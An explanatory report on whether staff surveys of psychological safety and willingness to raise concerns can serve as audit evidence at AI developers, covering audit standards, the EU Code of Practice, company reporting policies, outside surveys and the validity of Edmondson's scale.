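# Employee surveys of psychological safety and willingness to raise concerns as audit evidence at AI developers

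## What can a staff survey tell an auditor about raising concerns?

In a survey of psychological safety, staff report, usually without giving their names, how safe they feel raising a problem, admitting a mistake or disagreeing with a colleague. Researchers developed the method to study work teams, and hospitals and other hazardous industries have used it for years. Auditors of companies that develop advanced AI systems could also use it, because they need to know whether staff who see a safety problem would report it.

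An audit compares what an organisation does with a criterion and reaches a conclusion. In a governance audit of an AI developer, the auditor examines how the company makes and checks its decisions about safety, rather than how a particular model behaves. The criterion may be a law, a code such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or the company's own policy. Under such a policy, for example, anyone might be able to report a safety concern in confidence and be due an answer within thirty days. The auditor would look for evidence that people can report in confidence and that they get answers on time, then report how far practice matches the policy.

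*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent outsiders audit the leading AI developers. These auditors would verify a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, regulation and industry best practice, with access to governance records and staff interviews as well as the models. Companies can also audit themselves. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), an internal audit team reports to a board committee, so that it does not depend on the managers whose work it checks, and external auditors supply the expertise the team lacks.

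Campos and colleagues also argue that such an audit should cover the raising of concerns, because much of the risk at a developer is visible only to people several levels below senior management, who may stumble on a new hazard by chance. Managers at each level have an incentive to pass good news upward, so senior management may learn only a small fraction of what it needs to know. A formal reporting channel, such as a hotline, a designated officer or a board contact, lets staff report bad news without going through those managers.

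### When nobody reports anything

If a developer's channel received no safety reports last year, there may have been nothing to report, or several people may have seen something and kept it to themselves. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, uses "silence" only for the second case, in which staff withhold suggestions, concerns or information about problems from someone higher up. The channel's records would look the same in either case.

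How much an auditor can infer from an empty reporting channel depends on how likely employees are to report problems. Suppose ten employees each notice a different safety problem and decide independently whether to report it. If each has a 50% chance of reporting, the chance that the channel stays empty is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about one in a thousand. If each has a 5% chance, it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. An empty channel is therefore strong evidence against there being ten such problems in the first case, but very weak evidence in the second. The auditor needs some idea of that likelihood, which the channel's own records cannot provide.

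Research on employee silence gives little reason to assume that staff are likely to raise concerns. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports interviews with 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries, 34 of whom had at least once felt unable to raise with a boss an issue they thought important. Yet about half of the 40 said they were generally comfortable speaking up. Since only six had never held back, at least a third of the interviewees must have been generally comfortable but silent on something that mattered, so a broad survey question about comfort can miss such silence. Many of those with partial reservations could talk about a specific task or project but not about wider problems in the organisation. The sample was small and made up of part-time business students who volunteered, so the study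 cannot show how common silence is at an AI developer.

The interviewees' reasons matter because they call for different remedies. Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" came up in 30% of the interviews, damage to working relationships in 27.5%, futility in 25%, and retaliation or punishment in 22.5%. (Most people gave more than one reason.) A company could stop dismissing people for speaking up, and staff who expect no one to act could still stay silent. SIOP, the professional society of industrial and organisational psychologists, points to some evidence that such apathy may be more common than fear. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* summarises three studies by Morrison, See and Pan that trace silence to a feeling of powerlessness. Research by Detert and Edmondson, reported in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, found that people who are reluctant to speak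 up don't always feel afraid. If a survey's only question is "are you afraid to speak up?", someone who will stay quiet could honestly answer "no".

Silence also tends to be shared. In the study by Milliken and colleagues, 26 of the 34 who had held back believed that colleagues knew of the same issue and were just as uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others. *Sounds of Silence* traces silence across a whole organisation to the top, with managers' fear of negative feedback as one of two main causes. If that is right, the ten employees in the calculation do not decide independently. Whatever discourages one probably discourages the rest, which makes an empty channel even weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

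A survey has an advantage over the reporting channel's records because it goes to everyone, including people who have never reported anything, and asks about their expectations before any report exists. Some people who keep quiet about problems will also keep quiet in the survey, but others may answer it, and an auditor who read only the channel's files would hear from none of them.

### Psychological safety, climate and willingness

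Several neighbouring ideas go by similar names in this field, and a survey may measure one while its readers think of another.

Psychological safety is a shared belief within a team that members can ask questions, admit errors or disagree without being punished or humiliated. The best-known measure is a short scale by the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson. Speak-up climate is broader. It is the staff's shared perception of whether their organisation welcomes concerns, acts on them and protects those who raise them. A team can have psychological safety even if the speak-up climate around it is poor. For example, an engineer may trust her closest colleagues completely but expect trouble if she uses the company's hotline.

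Willingness to raise concerns is an individual's stated readiness to report a problem, as distinct from having reported one. Retaliation is harm someone suffers at work for raising a concern, ranging from dismissal to exclusion from meetings. The milder forms need attention because several people Milliken and colleagues interviewed worried more about becoming outcasts than about their jobs. A company that counts only dismissals and demotions would not record ostracism as retaliation.

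Culture and climate also differ, although many writers use the words interchangeably. PSNet's *Culture of Safety* (2019), a primer for health care, describes safety culture as the values, beliefs and norms that staff share and that influence how they act. Much of this is habit, and people are not good at describing their own habits. Climate is what staff currently perceive, such as whether the last person to object got a hearing and whether a boss who asks for bad news means it. A questionnaire can measure these perceptions, but it measures values and habits only indirectly. This is why the Canada Energy Regulator's *Safety Culture Assessment Guidance*, written for pipeline companies, warns against relying on questionnaires alone. It asks for at least three of these methods: surveys, document reviews, observation of work, interviews and focus groups.

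The distinction between culture and climate also affects timing. The pipeline guidance recommends a full assessment of culture every three to five years, and Brundage and colleagues place safety culture among the slow-changing things that auditors can examine periodically. Climate may change much faster. One badly handled complaint could change what a whole department expects, and a survey taken before it would not show the change. Perceptions also differ within an organisation. According to PSNet, they can be good in one hospital unit and bad in the next, or good among managers and bad among frontline staff, so a single figure for the whole organisation may not describe anyone's experience.

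### What auditors require of evidence

Financial auditors have long had rules for what counts as good evidence, and these carry over fairly well to staff surveys. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the standards that many countries adopt. Its ISA 500 covers evidence in audits of financial statements, and Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, publishes it as *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500, Audit Evidence* (2023). The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers other subjects, which could include how a company handles concerns. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would strengthen ISA 500's requirements on relevance and reliability, but it is a draft, open for comment until December 15, 2026. The existing text applies until the standards are final, which the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026)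 targets for the fourth quarter of 2027.

Both standards define audit evidence as the information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion. Its quality depends on relevance and reliability, and its quantity is called sufficiency. More evidence may not make up for poor quality, so even ten thousand survey answers may be of little use if the question was badly chosen.

Evidence is relevant if it has a logical connection with the point the auditor wants to establish, and this depends on the direction of the test. IAASA gives the example of a company's debts to its suppliers. Checking the recorded debts can show whether the books overstate them, but to find debts that the books leave out, the auditor must look at unpaid invoices or later payments. Similarly, the files from a reporting channel can show whether the company dealt properly with the concerns it received, but a staff survey is one of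 the few sources of evidence about concerns that nobody filed.

Reliability depends on where information comes from and how the auditor obtained it. Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from independent sources outside the organisation, if the auditor obtained it directly, and if it is an original rather than a copy. A company's slide showing last year's average survey score is weak on all three counts. When the audited company produced the information itself, ISA 500 also requires the auditor to evaluate whether it is reliable enough for the purpose, including, where necessary, whether it is accurate, complete, precise and detailed. For a survey, this means asking whether contractors received the questionnaire, whether anyone removed a team from the results, and whether the results are broken down enough to show the group that tests models for dangerous capabilities. If the company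 hired a survey firm, that firm's competence and objectivity also matter.

How much evidence an auditor needs depends on the risk of a wrong conclusion, the strength of the evidence the auditor already has, and the kind of conclusion. Under the IAASB's rules for non-financial subjects, "reasonable assurance" allows the auditor to state positively that the company meets the criterion. "Limited assurance" requires less work and supports only a statement that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest otherwise. Assurance about a whole period is generally harder to obtain than assurance about a single moment, so a survey that was open for two weeks in March is weaker evidence for a conclusion about a longer period.

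Auditors would class a staff survey as a form of inquiry, in which the auditor or the company asks people who may know. Under ISA 500, inquiry alone is not ordinarily enough to show that a control works, although it may well reveal that something is wrong. Bad survey results are therefore stronger evidence than good ones. If forty engineers write that they would not dare report a failed safety test, the auditor has a serious matter to pursue. Answers that they would report it are only statements of intention, so the auditor still needs to see what the company did with actual reports.

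### Four claims that need different evidence

"Our staff can raise concerns" is too loose a statement to audit. It may stand for any of four claims:

1. Staff know the reporting channels.
2. Staff say that they would use them.
3. Staff who used them met with good treatment.
4. Concerns reach people who can act on them.

Evidence for one claim does not replace evidence for another. Under ISA 500, for example, evidence that stock exists does not establish its value.

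A survey is a good way to find out whether staff know the channels for raising concerns, especially if it asks them to name the right contact rather than agree that they could. It can also show whether staff say they would use those channels, as long as the auditor reports the answers as willingness rather than conduct. It is less useful for learning how people fared after reporting, because most respondents know this only from hearsay. Ordinary staff, very often including the person who raised the concern, also see little of what happens to it after it is submitted.

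A hypothetical developer has 500 employees, 400 of whom answered its annual survey. Of those, 384 (96%) correctly named the officer who receives safety concerns. During the year, twelve employees reported concerns about a forthcoming model to that officer. He forwarded all twelve reports to the head of the product team, whose bonus depended on the release date, and she closed them. The safety committee, the only body that could delay the release, did not see any of the reports.

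The 96% is accurate, but it would have been the same if the committee had read every report on the day it arrived. The survey's average would also have shown little about how the twelve people who reported concerns were treated. Suppose all twelve answered a five-point question about fair treatment with the lowest mark, 1, and the other 388 respondents, who had no experience of reporting a concern, answered 4. The company's average would be 3.91, compared with 4.00 if the twelve had also answered 4. To find out what happened to the concerns, the auditor would have to trace the twelve reports from the officer's inbox to the product head's desk, and then look for them in the committee's minutes.

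## What do AI rules and developers now do about staff surveys?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI mentions staff surveys. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, appeared in July 2025 and applies to companies with the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

Under Measure 8.3, companies that sign the code promise to promote a healthy risk culture and to take appropriate steps so that the people who manage systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models) do so in a reasoned and balanced way. The measure gives seven example indicators of such a culture. One is that anonymous surveys show that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so and understand the company's framework, its written plan for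 managing these risks. Another is that staff actively use internal reporting channels and the company acts on their reports appropriately.

The other five indicators concern how the company behaves. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the framework to staff, and people can challenge decisions about risk. Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and those who assess risks have enough independence to do it without bias. The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year, and it does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks if they have good reason to believe the information is true. The survey is the only one of the seven indicators that draws on what staff think.

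### What an example indicator requires

A company can sign the code, never survey its staff and still comply with Measure 8.3. The indicators are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a company could rely on other indicators or on something not listed. Signing is also voluntary, since the code is one way for a company to meet its legal obligations under the EU's AI Act.

The code uses firmer wording elsewhere. Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for what, describes four arrangements, such as a board committee that oversees systemic risk. The code presumes that a company complies with Measure 8.1 if it adopts all four, as appropriate for its risks. Measure 8.3 contains no such presumption. The code's glossary also defines "including" to mean that the items that follow are the minimum required, but the code introduces the survey with "examples of" instead. Neither a good survey result nor the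 lack of a survey is therefore enough to show whether a company complies.

Surveys may still matter in practice, because companies must be able to show what they have done. Measure 10.1 requires them to document their processes, measures and key decisions for managing systemic risk, and to give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. In the glossary, managing systemic risk includes governance measures, such as those on risk culture. If the AI Office asks how a company knows that its risk culture is healthy, a survey is an obvious answer, and a company without one needs other evidence. But Measure 10.1 does not specifically require companies to keep the raw responses, so a company might keep only a slide showing the average score.

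Measure 8.3 describes a result that a survey might find, but sets no pass mark. Suppose one company surveys 400 employees and 280 of them (70%) report that they are comfortable raising concerns, while another company never asks. The first company has learned something useful, but unlike the second, it now has a record of 120 people who did not say they were comfortable. Nobody can tell from the code whether 70% is good enough, and a cautious lawyer might advise the first company to stop asking.

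The code also leaves open how often to survey, who should do it, what to ask and how many people must answer. Interviews by Milliken and colleagues showed that comfort is a rather weak substitute for willingness. The three findings in the survey indicator also need separate figures. If 95% of staff know the channels, 90% understand the framework and 55% are comfortable raising concerns, a company could report an average of 80% and hide the 55%, which is the only result of the three that should worry an auditor.

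Staff may also trust one channel and not another. The experts who led the drafting thought that current legal protection for whistleblowers was too limited, and recommended that the AI Office open its own channel for AI-related disclosures, with anonymous communication and response deadlines. An employee could be willing to write to a regulator but not to use the company's hotline. A survey question about "channels" in general would not reveal this difference, which the company's board would need to know about.

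*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, is a template that developers can adapt for their own policies. It draws mainly on the EU code and turns the example into a commitment by having its fictional company promise regular anonymous surveys of staff about risk awareness and comfort raising concerns. METR cautions that the template does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

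An auditor could test this promise more easily than the EU's indicator by checking whether the company ran the survey and kept the answers anonymous. But "regularly" is vague, and a company could keep the promise while its results got worse every year. The template also doesn't cover whether staff know about the reporting channels. To be useful to an auditor, a policy would need to set a fixed schedule and state which results would lead the company to act.

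In the United States, AI developers may hire outside auditors before there are standards for what to audit. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so it is too early to tell whether they will mention culture or surveys. A reporting channel would fit naturally under internal controls, but a survey of what staff expect to happen if they use it fits less well. Until the standards exist, the companies' own policies are an obvious criterion for auditors.

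### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, took effect on July 8, 2026. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report from options that include the officer responsible for the policy and at least one executive who does not answer to that officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

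Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, document its findings and protect the people who made the reports from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates on reports, substantiated or not, and hears promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. In March 2026 Anthropic also published a revised reporting policy, which added channels and gave employees a way to ask informally about a possible breach. The informal option could help people who have noticed something odd but aren't sure it is a violation.

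About once a year, Anthropic will also commission a third party to review whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments, but not whether the outcomes were good. For example, the reviewer could check that the board received its four quarterly updates and that every report has a file. Anthropic would still have followed the procedure if all four updates stated that nobody had reported anything.

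A survey could help the board interpret four empty updates. The policy's governance commitments do not include one, although METR has reviewed a survey of Anthropic's staff. A survey could also test whether staff know about and believe the company's other promises. For instance, Anthropic commits not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid criticising the company) in a way that would discourage employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Employees who have never heard of this commitment may still keep quiet.

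OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, differently from AI safety concerns, such as unsafe model behaviour or gaps in the launch process. OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns as part of their normal work, because judging them often requires a lot of context. Anyone who is uncomfortable doing that, or who thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to the compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports.

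OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and, barring special circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. The policy sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. The compliance team reviews these with experts to see whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI does not regard as a formal investigation. The team may pass a concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, and it tells the person who raised it when the review is over. An auditor who tested only whether OpenAI met its 30-day target would therefore learn little about how it handles safety concerns, the reports that matter most here.

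The policy does include something close to a survey of people who have used a reporting channel. After an investigation into certain kinds of concern, including retaliation and harassment, OpenAI may contact the person 30 to 45 days later to ask whether they need support or have suffered retaliation. Records of these conversations would give an auditor the first-hand accounts that an all-staff survey mostly lacks.

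But this check-in is optional for OpenAI and is part of its misconduct process, so an engineer who raised a concern about a model might never receive one. It also comes early, and someone who suffered no harm in the first 45 days might still get a poor performance review six months later. An auditor could ask OpenAI to extend the practice to safety concerns and repeat it after the next round of reviews and promotions.

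OpenAI's policy does not commit the company to surveying staff in general. No developer appears to have published results from surveying its own staff on whether they would report a safety problem.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reported for NPR on October 9 that three fired OpenAI employees accused the company of punishing them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI disputes this and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

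A staff survey could not settle who is right. OpenAI's policy defines retaliation as adverse action taken because someone exercised their rights under the policy, or intended to discourage people from raising concerns, so an auditor would need evidence of the reasons for the dismissals. Useful evidence would include what the three had said and to whom, when the company began investigating their handling of information, and who decided to dismiss them. The most useful comparison would probably be with people who mishandled similar information but had never raised safety concerns. If OpenAI had only warned those people, its explanation would look much weaker.

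A survey could show how the dispute affected the people who stayed. If many of them believe their former colleagues, they may keep their own concerns to themselves, whether or not those colleagues are right. A survey from September might give quite a different picture of the company from one taken in November.

The dismissals also show a gap in any survey of current staff, because people who have lost their jobs don't receive the questionnaire. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees retaliated against ten of them and dismissed all ten. Even if the other 990 all responded, each could truthfully say they had never suffered retaliation. An auditor would have to contact former employees, after checking that no agreement with the company prevented them from talking.

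### Ratings and surveys from outside

Outside raters don't fill the gap either. December 2025 ratings of developers' safety frameworks credit xAI for an employee survey, but that survey is about AI progress. Employees' expectations of what AI will be able to do may help a company plan, but they don't show an auditor whether those employees would report a failed safety test. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, sends its questionnaire to the companies rather than to their staff, so an auditor should treat any answers about speaking up much like other statements from management.

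The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of employees in AI, surveys employees directly. It developed its survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and questions. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The questions cover awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, disclosure channels and how companies evaluate concerns. The core part takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. AIWI plans to publish a report, but its survey page has no results.

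Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI has to check that respondents work at these companies without learning who they are. It recruits people through routes that give some indication of their employer, and asks trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer. It also looks for odd patterns in how people complete the survey and removes answers that contradict each other. These checks should keep out most casual impostors, but probably not someone who left one of the companies a month earlier.

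The checks also appear to conflict with AIWI's promise of privacy. AIWI advertises that it collects no metadata, yet it lists monitoring of metadata on survey completion among its checks. It may mean only that it does not record IP addresses or anything else that could identify a person, but an employee who fears exposure might notice the contradiction and close the page. Verifying respondents does conflict with protecting their privacy, because any extra information that helps confirm that a respondent is genuine could also help someone identify them.

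For an audit of one developer, AIWI's results would have two further weaknesses. People decide for themselves whether to take part, so there is no response rate to compare with a staff list, and those with a grievance may be the most likely to answer. The results would also describe the six companies together, because respondents don't have to name their employer and AIWI does not intend to compare or rank companies. AIWI points out that nobody can help or hurt their employer by answering, which may well make the answers more honest. An auditor could use the results to choose interview topics, for example by asking whether a barrier that many respondents mentioned exists at the company under audit.

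### The 82% figure

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a more dramatic number, from a survey that Movchan Agency released in October 2026. It says 82% of AI workers had stayed silent about safety concerns in internal meetings. The article's fuller description is broader, covering workers who had kept quiet in a meeting about "a safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because speaking felt professionally risky.

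This question covers more than one kind of concern, so a "yes" does not show which kind the person had. Suppose 82 of 100 respondents said "yes". All 82 might have kept quiet about a dangerous model, or ten might have done so while the other 72 kept quiet about a chatbot's factual errors or an exaggerated sales claim. The result would be 82% in both cases, so the headline about safety does not follow from the answers.

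The question also counts silence only if professional risk was a reason for it. Someone who kept quiet about a safety problem because nobody would have acted on it, and who saw no professional risk, should answer "no". The survey could therefore understate silence even as the headline overstates silence about safety. Of those who had stayed silent, 42% feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% feared losing equity. But the question had already screened out people whose only reason was futility, so these figures cannot show whether fear is a more common cause of silence than futility.

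Percentages like these are also hard to interpret without knowing which group they describe. Mousicos reports that 54% had stayed silent more than once. If that is 54% of all respondents, another 28% had stayed silent exactly once. If it is 54% of those who had ever stayed silent, only about 44% of all respondents had done so more than once.

The term "AI workers" raises the same problem, since it could cover both a researcher who trains frontier models and a programmer who adds a chatbot to a shop's website. Suppose the survey had 500 respondents, 20 of them at leading developers. The overall figure could be 82%, or 410 people answering "yes", whether all or none of those 20 did. Before using the figure, an auditor of a leading developer would need to know how many people responded, where they worked and how the agency found them.

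Even if the sample were perfect, 82% would not show that silence is especially common in AI. Milliken and colleagues interviewed employees from ordinary industries and found that 85% had held back at least once. The questions and samples differ too much for a proper comparison, but both figures count anyone who has stayed silent even once. Someone who raised twenty concerns and withheld one therefore counts as silent, just like someone who never raised any, and most people who have worked for a few years can probably remember at least one such occasion.

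An auditor would learn more by asking about a fixed period and separating noticing a problem from reporting it: "Did you notice a safety problem in the past twelve months that you thought someone senior should know about? If so, did you tell anyone who could act on it?" If 40 out of 100 respondents noticed a problem and 30 of those told someone, ten kept quiet, which is 10% of all respondents but 25% of those who had noticed a problem. The 25% is more useful for judging what an empty reporting channel means, although it still depends on people recognising problems and answering truthfully.

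## Do psychological safety scales measure readiness to report a danger?

A company that wants to survey its staff can use a published scale, which is a set of statements that people rate, with the ratings combined into a single score. Most research on psychological safety uses the seven-item scale that Edmondson introduced in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), or a version of it. Two decades of use make it an obvious choice for an AI developer, but Edmondson built it to explain how teams learn, and an auditor wants to know whether someone would report a danger.

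### Seven statements about a team

Respondents rate how far they agree with each of the seven statements. The four favourable statements are that it is safe to take a risk on the team, that members can bring up problems, that nobody would deliberately undermine the respondent's efforts, and that colleagues value and use the respondent's skills. The three unfavourable statements are that the team often holds mistakes against people, that members sometimes reject others for being different, and that it is difficult to ask for help. Disagreeing with the unfavourable statements raises the score.

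Edmondson mixed favourable and unfavourable statements because some people agree with almost anything, or tick the same box all the way down. Suppose someone ticks 5 ("strongly agree") for every statement on a five-point version. If all seven statements were favourable, that person would score 5. With three of them reversed, so that a 5 counts as a 1, the score is (4 × 5 + 3 × 1) / 7, or about 3.3, close to the middle of the scale. Careless answers still add noise, but ticking "strongly agree" throughout no longer produces a high score.

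The study took place at an office furniture maker with about 5,000 employees. Edmondson first sat in on meetings of eight teams and held 17 interviews, then wrote new survey items based partly on the interviews. She then surveyed 53 teams from sales, manufacturing, product development and other areas, and 427 people in 51 of them responded. Managers outside each team who received its work rated the team separately.

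Edmondson found that psychological safety went with "learning behaviour", such as asking for feedback, discussing errors and trying new methods. The correlation between a team's safety score and its learning behaviour was 0.80 when team members rated both, and 0.60 when the outside managers rated the learning (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The lower figure is better evidence, because cheerful team members may rate everything about their team generously. Edmondson points out that a survey taken at one time cannot show which causes which, and that teams at other companies may differ.

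All of this learning behaviour concerns the team's own work. A team that discusses its errors openly may well be good at finding flaws in a safety test, but the study did not examine what members do when someone more senior wants to ignore a flaw.

### How consistent are the answers?

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives consistent results. The usual statistic for a scale is Cronbach's alpha, which shows how strongly the answers to its items rise and fall together from one person to the next. With k items, the formula is:

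α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If people who rate one item highly also tend to rate the others highly, total scores vary widely, the fraction in the formula becomes small and alpha approaches 1.

Suppose four employees rate three statements from 1 to 5. The second statement is unfavourable, so the analyst reverses its scores by subtracting each from 6.

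| Employee | Safe to take a risk | Mistakes held against you (answer) | Mistakes held against you (reversed) | Can bring up problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The item variances are 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which add up to 5.5, and the variance of the totals is 14.5. Alpha is therefore 3/2 × (1 − 5.5/14.5), or 0.93.

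If the analyst forgot to reverse the second item, the totals would be 12, 9, 7 and 8, with a variance of only 3.5, and alpha would be −0.86. A negative alpha strongly suggests a mistake. The average answer in this example is exactly 3.0 either way, so an auditor who sees only the average could miss the error. With the raw responses, the auditor could find it in minutes.

Edmondson's scale had an alpha of 0.82, which researchers generally consider good. If the seven items have similar variances, the average correlation between them is about 0.39. Adding seven more items of the same kind would raise alpha to about 0.90 but would not bring the scale any closer to measuring whether anyone would report a danger.

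A high alpha does not show that a scale's items measure what the scale is named after. In *Intention without action*, Oelrich (2021) measured "fear of retaliation" with three questions: whether people feared negative consequences on the job, whether they feared that nobody would investigate the case thoroughly, and whether they doubted that the company would keep their identity confidential. Alpha was again 0.82. But the second question is about futility, and someone with no fear of punishment could answer "absolutely true". A company could therefore improve its score by investigating more thoroughly while continuing to punish people who report.

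### What else might the score reflect?

Construct validity is the degree to which a set of questions measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers can check it with factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people tend to answer alike. In Edmondson's data, the psychological safety items formed their own group, separate from the items on learning behaviour and on the team's confidence in its abilities.

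Trust was harder to separate from psychological safety. In theory, people who trust their colleagues give them the benefit of the doubt, while people who feel psychologically safe expect to receive it. But the survey item stating that nobody would undermine the respondent's efforts could measure either one, and Edmondson concluded that her data could not definitively distinguish psychological safety from related concepts.

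People's opinion of their manager may also affect the score. *Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) combined results from 136 independent samples, covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. Among individuals, psychological safety correlated at 0.44 with good relations with a leader. Some correlation is expected, since leaders strongly affect how safe a team feels. But it was 0.45 when the same person rated both and only 0.29 when different people did. For groups, the figures were 0.44 and 0.15. Part of the correlation therefore probably comes from respondents who like their manager and answer every question more positively as a result. This is a problem for an auditor, who most needs to know what staff would do when their manager is the obstacle.

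Comparisons between groups depend on measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of psychological safety give the same answers, apart from random error, whichever group they belong to. Researchers test for it by fitting the same statistical model to each group and checking whether each item is as strongly related to the overall score, and has the same baseline, in every group. If one office answers a single item 1.4 points lower because of a clumsy translation, its seven-item average falls by 0.2 and its staff appear to feel less safe than they do. These tests usually need a few hundred people per group, so a developer could rarely run them on its smaller teams.

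Employees at an AI developer are likely to misread the statement "It is safe to take a risk on this team." Edmondson meant interpersonal risk, such as admitting ignorance, but a safety researcher may think of a dangerous model and a product manager of a bold launch. Members of a team that never punishes anyone for skipping a test could honestly give the statement a high score.

The evidence on national differences is suggestive at best. Frazier and colleagues compared countries where people tend to feel threatened by uncertainty, such as Japan and Germany, with countries where people tolerate it better, such as the United States. The correlation between psychological safety and performance at work was 0.78 in the first group, based on only four samples, and 0.29 in the second. Psychological safety may matter more in the first group, or the scores may mean something different there. Oelrich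 surveyed people in China, Germany and Russia and had the questions translated into each language and back again. This catches translation errors, but people in another country or at another rank may still interpret a correctly translated question differently.

### From admitting a mistake to opposing a director

In the meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues, the outcome closest to reporting a danger is "voice", which they define as making suggestions to improve current practices and policies. Its correlation with psychological safety was 0.27. Random error in the two measures weakens the correlation, and correcting for it raised the figure to 0.31. Squaring 0.31 gives about 0.10, so differences in psychological safety are associated with roughly 10% of the variation in voice.

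That relationship is real but modest, and suggesting a better way to run meetings is very different from reporting a director. The meta-analysis does not include reporting wrongdoing among its outcomes. It also gives a reason to be careful with outcomes that rest on opinion, because psychological safety correlated at 0.40 with work performance when someone judged the performance, but at only 0.07 when researchers used objective measures. A report to a safety officer is more like an objective measure, since it either exists or does not.

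Voice may also be the wrong thing to look at, because an auditor is worried about silence. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) reports a meta-analysis in which the two were almost independent, with a correlation of −0.15. A person either speaks up or keeps quiet on any single issue, but can do a lot of both over a year. A researcher who objects to every weak benchmark but never mentions that the release schedule leaves no time for safety tests would score high on both voice and silence.

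According to Sherf and colleagues, psychological safety is more closely related to silence, while voice is more closely related to perceived impact, the belief that speaking up will change something. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, Psych Safety's summary of their paper, reports that psychological safety accounts for 85% of the explained variation in silence and perceived impact for 11%. For voice, the shares are 28% and 67% respectively. These are shares of the explained variation only, so they do not mean that the scale predicts 85% of silence.

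This partly supports the use of Edmondson's scale, because a low score may well point to problems that people are hiding. But none of the seven statements is about whether anyone acts on what people say. Staff who are comfortable with each other could give their team full marks even if they are convinced that the launch date will never move, whatever anyone says.

An engineer who agrees that her team tolerates mistakes might still hesitate to report a danger. Suppose a model due for release on Friday has failed a test of whether it helps people build weapons, and her director wants to release it anyway. Admitting her own mistake would have caused her some embarrassment among people she knows. Reporting the failed test means going to an officer she may never have met and accusing the director who decides on her promotion. Her colleagues may not support her, since they have worked on the model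 for months and want it released, and she may find it harder to stop their launch if they have been kind to her.

A 2007 study of police by Rothwell and Baldwin provides some evidence for this worry. According to *On the Appropriatness of Research Design*, Bjørkelo and Bye's review of whistleblowing research, the study found that a climate of friendship and team interest generally explained how willing people were to report misconduct, but not how often they had done so. This result may not carry over to AI developers because police forces are unusual workplaces, though both have close teams with a strong sense of mission.

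Employees who fear retaliation may still report wrongdoing. In a 1984 study of US federal employees by Miceli and Near, which Bjørkelo and Bye also discuss, employees who had reported wrongdoing outside their organisation saw the greatest risk of retaliation. Next came those who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet, then those who had reported it internally, and last those who had seen none and so had never had to decide whether to report. Miceli and Near measured these perceptions after the event, so the external whistleblowers may have been afraid because of how they had been treated. A survey average that mixes these four groups would partly reflect how many people had seen wrongdoing.

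### Do people do what they say they would?

Even if a survey asks "Would you report it?" instead of general questions about a team, the answers may not predict who actually reports. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 26 samples with 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to the intention to report than to actual reporting. The paper found only two studies that measured both intention and action, and the average correlation between the two was 0.05, which is close to zero.

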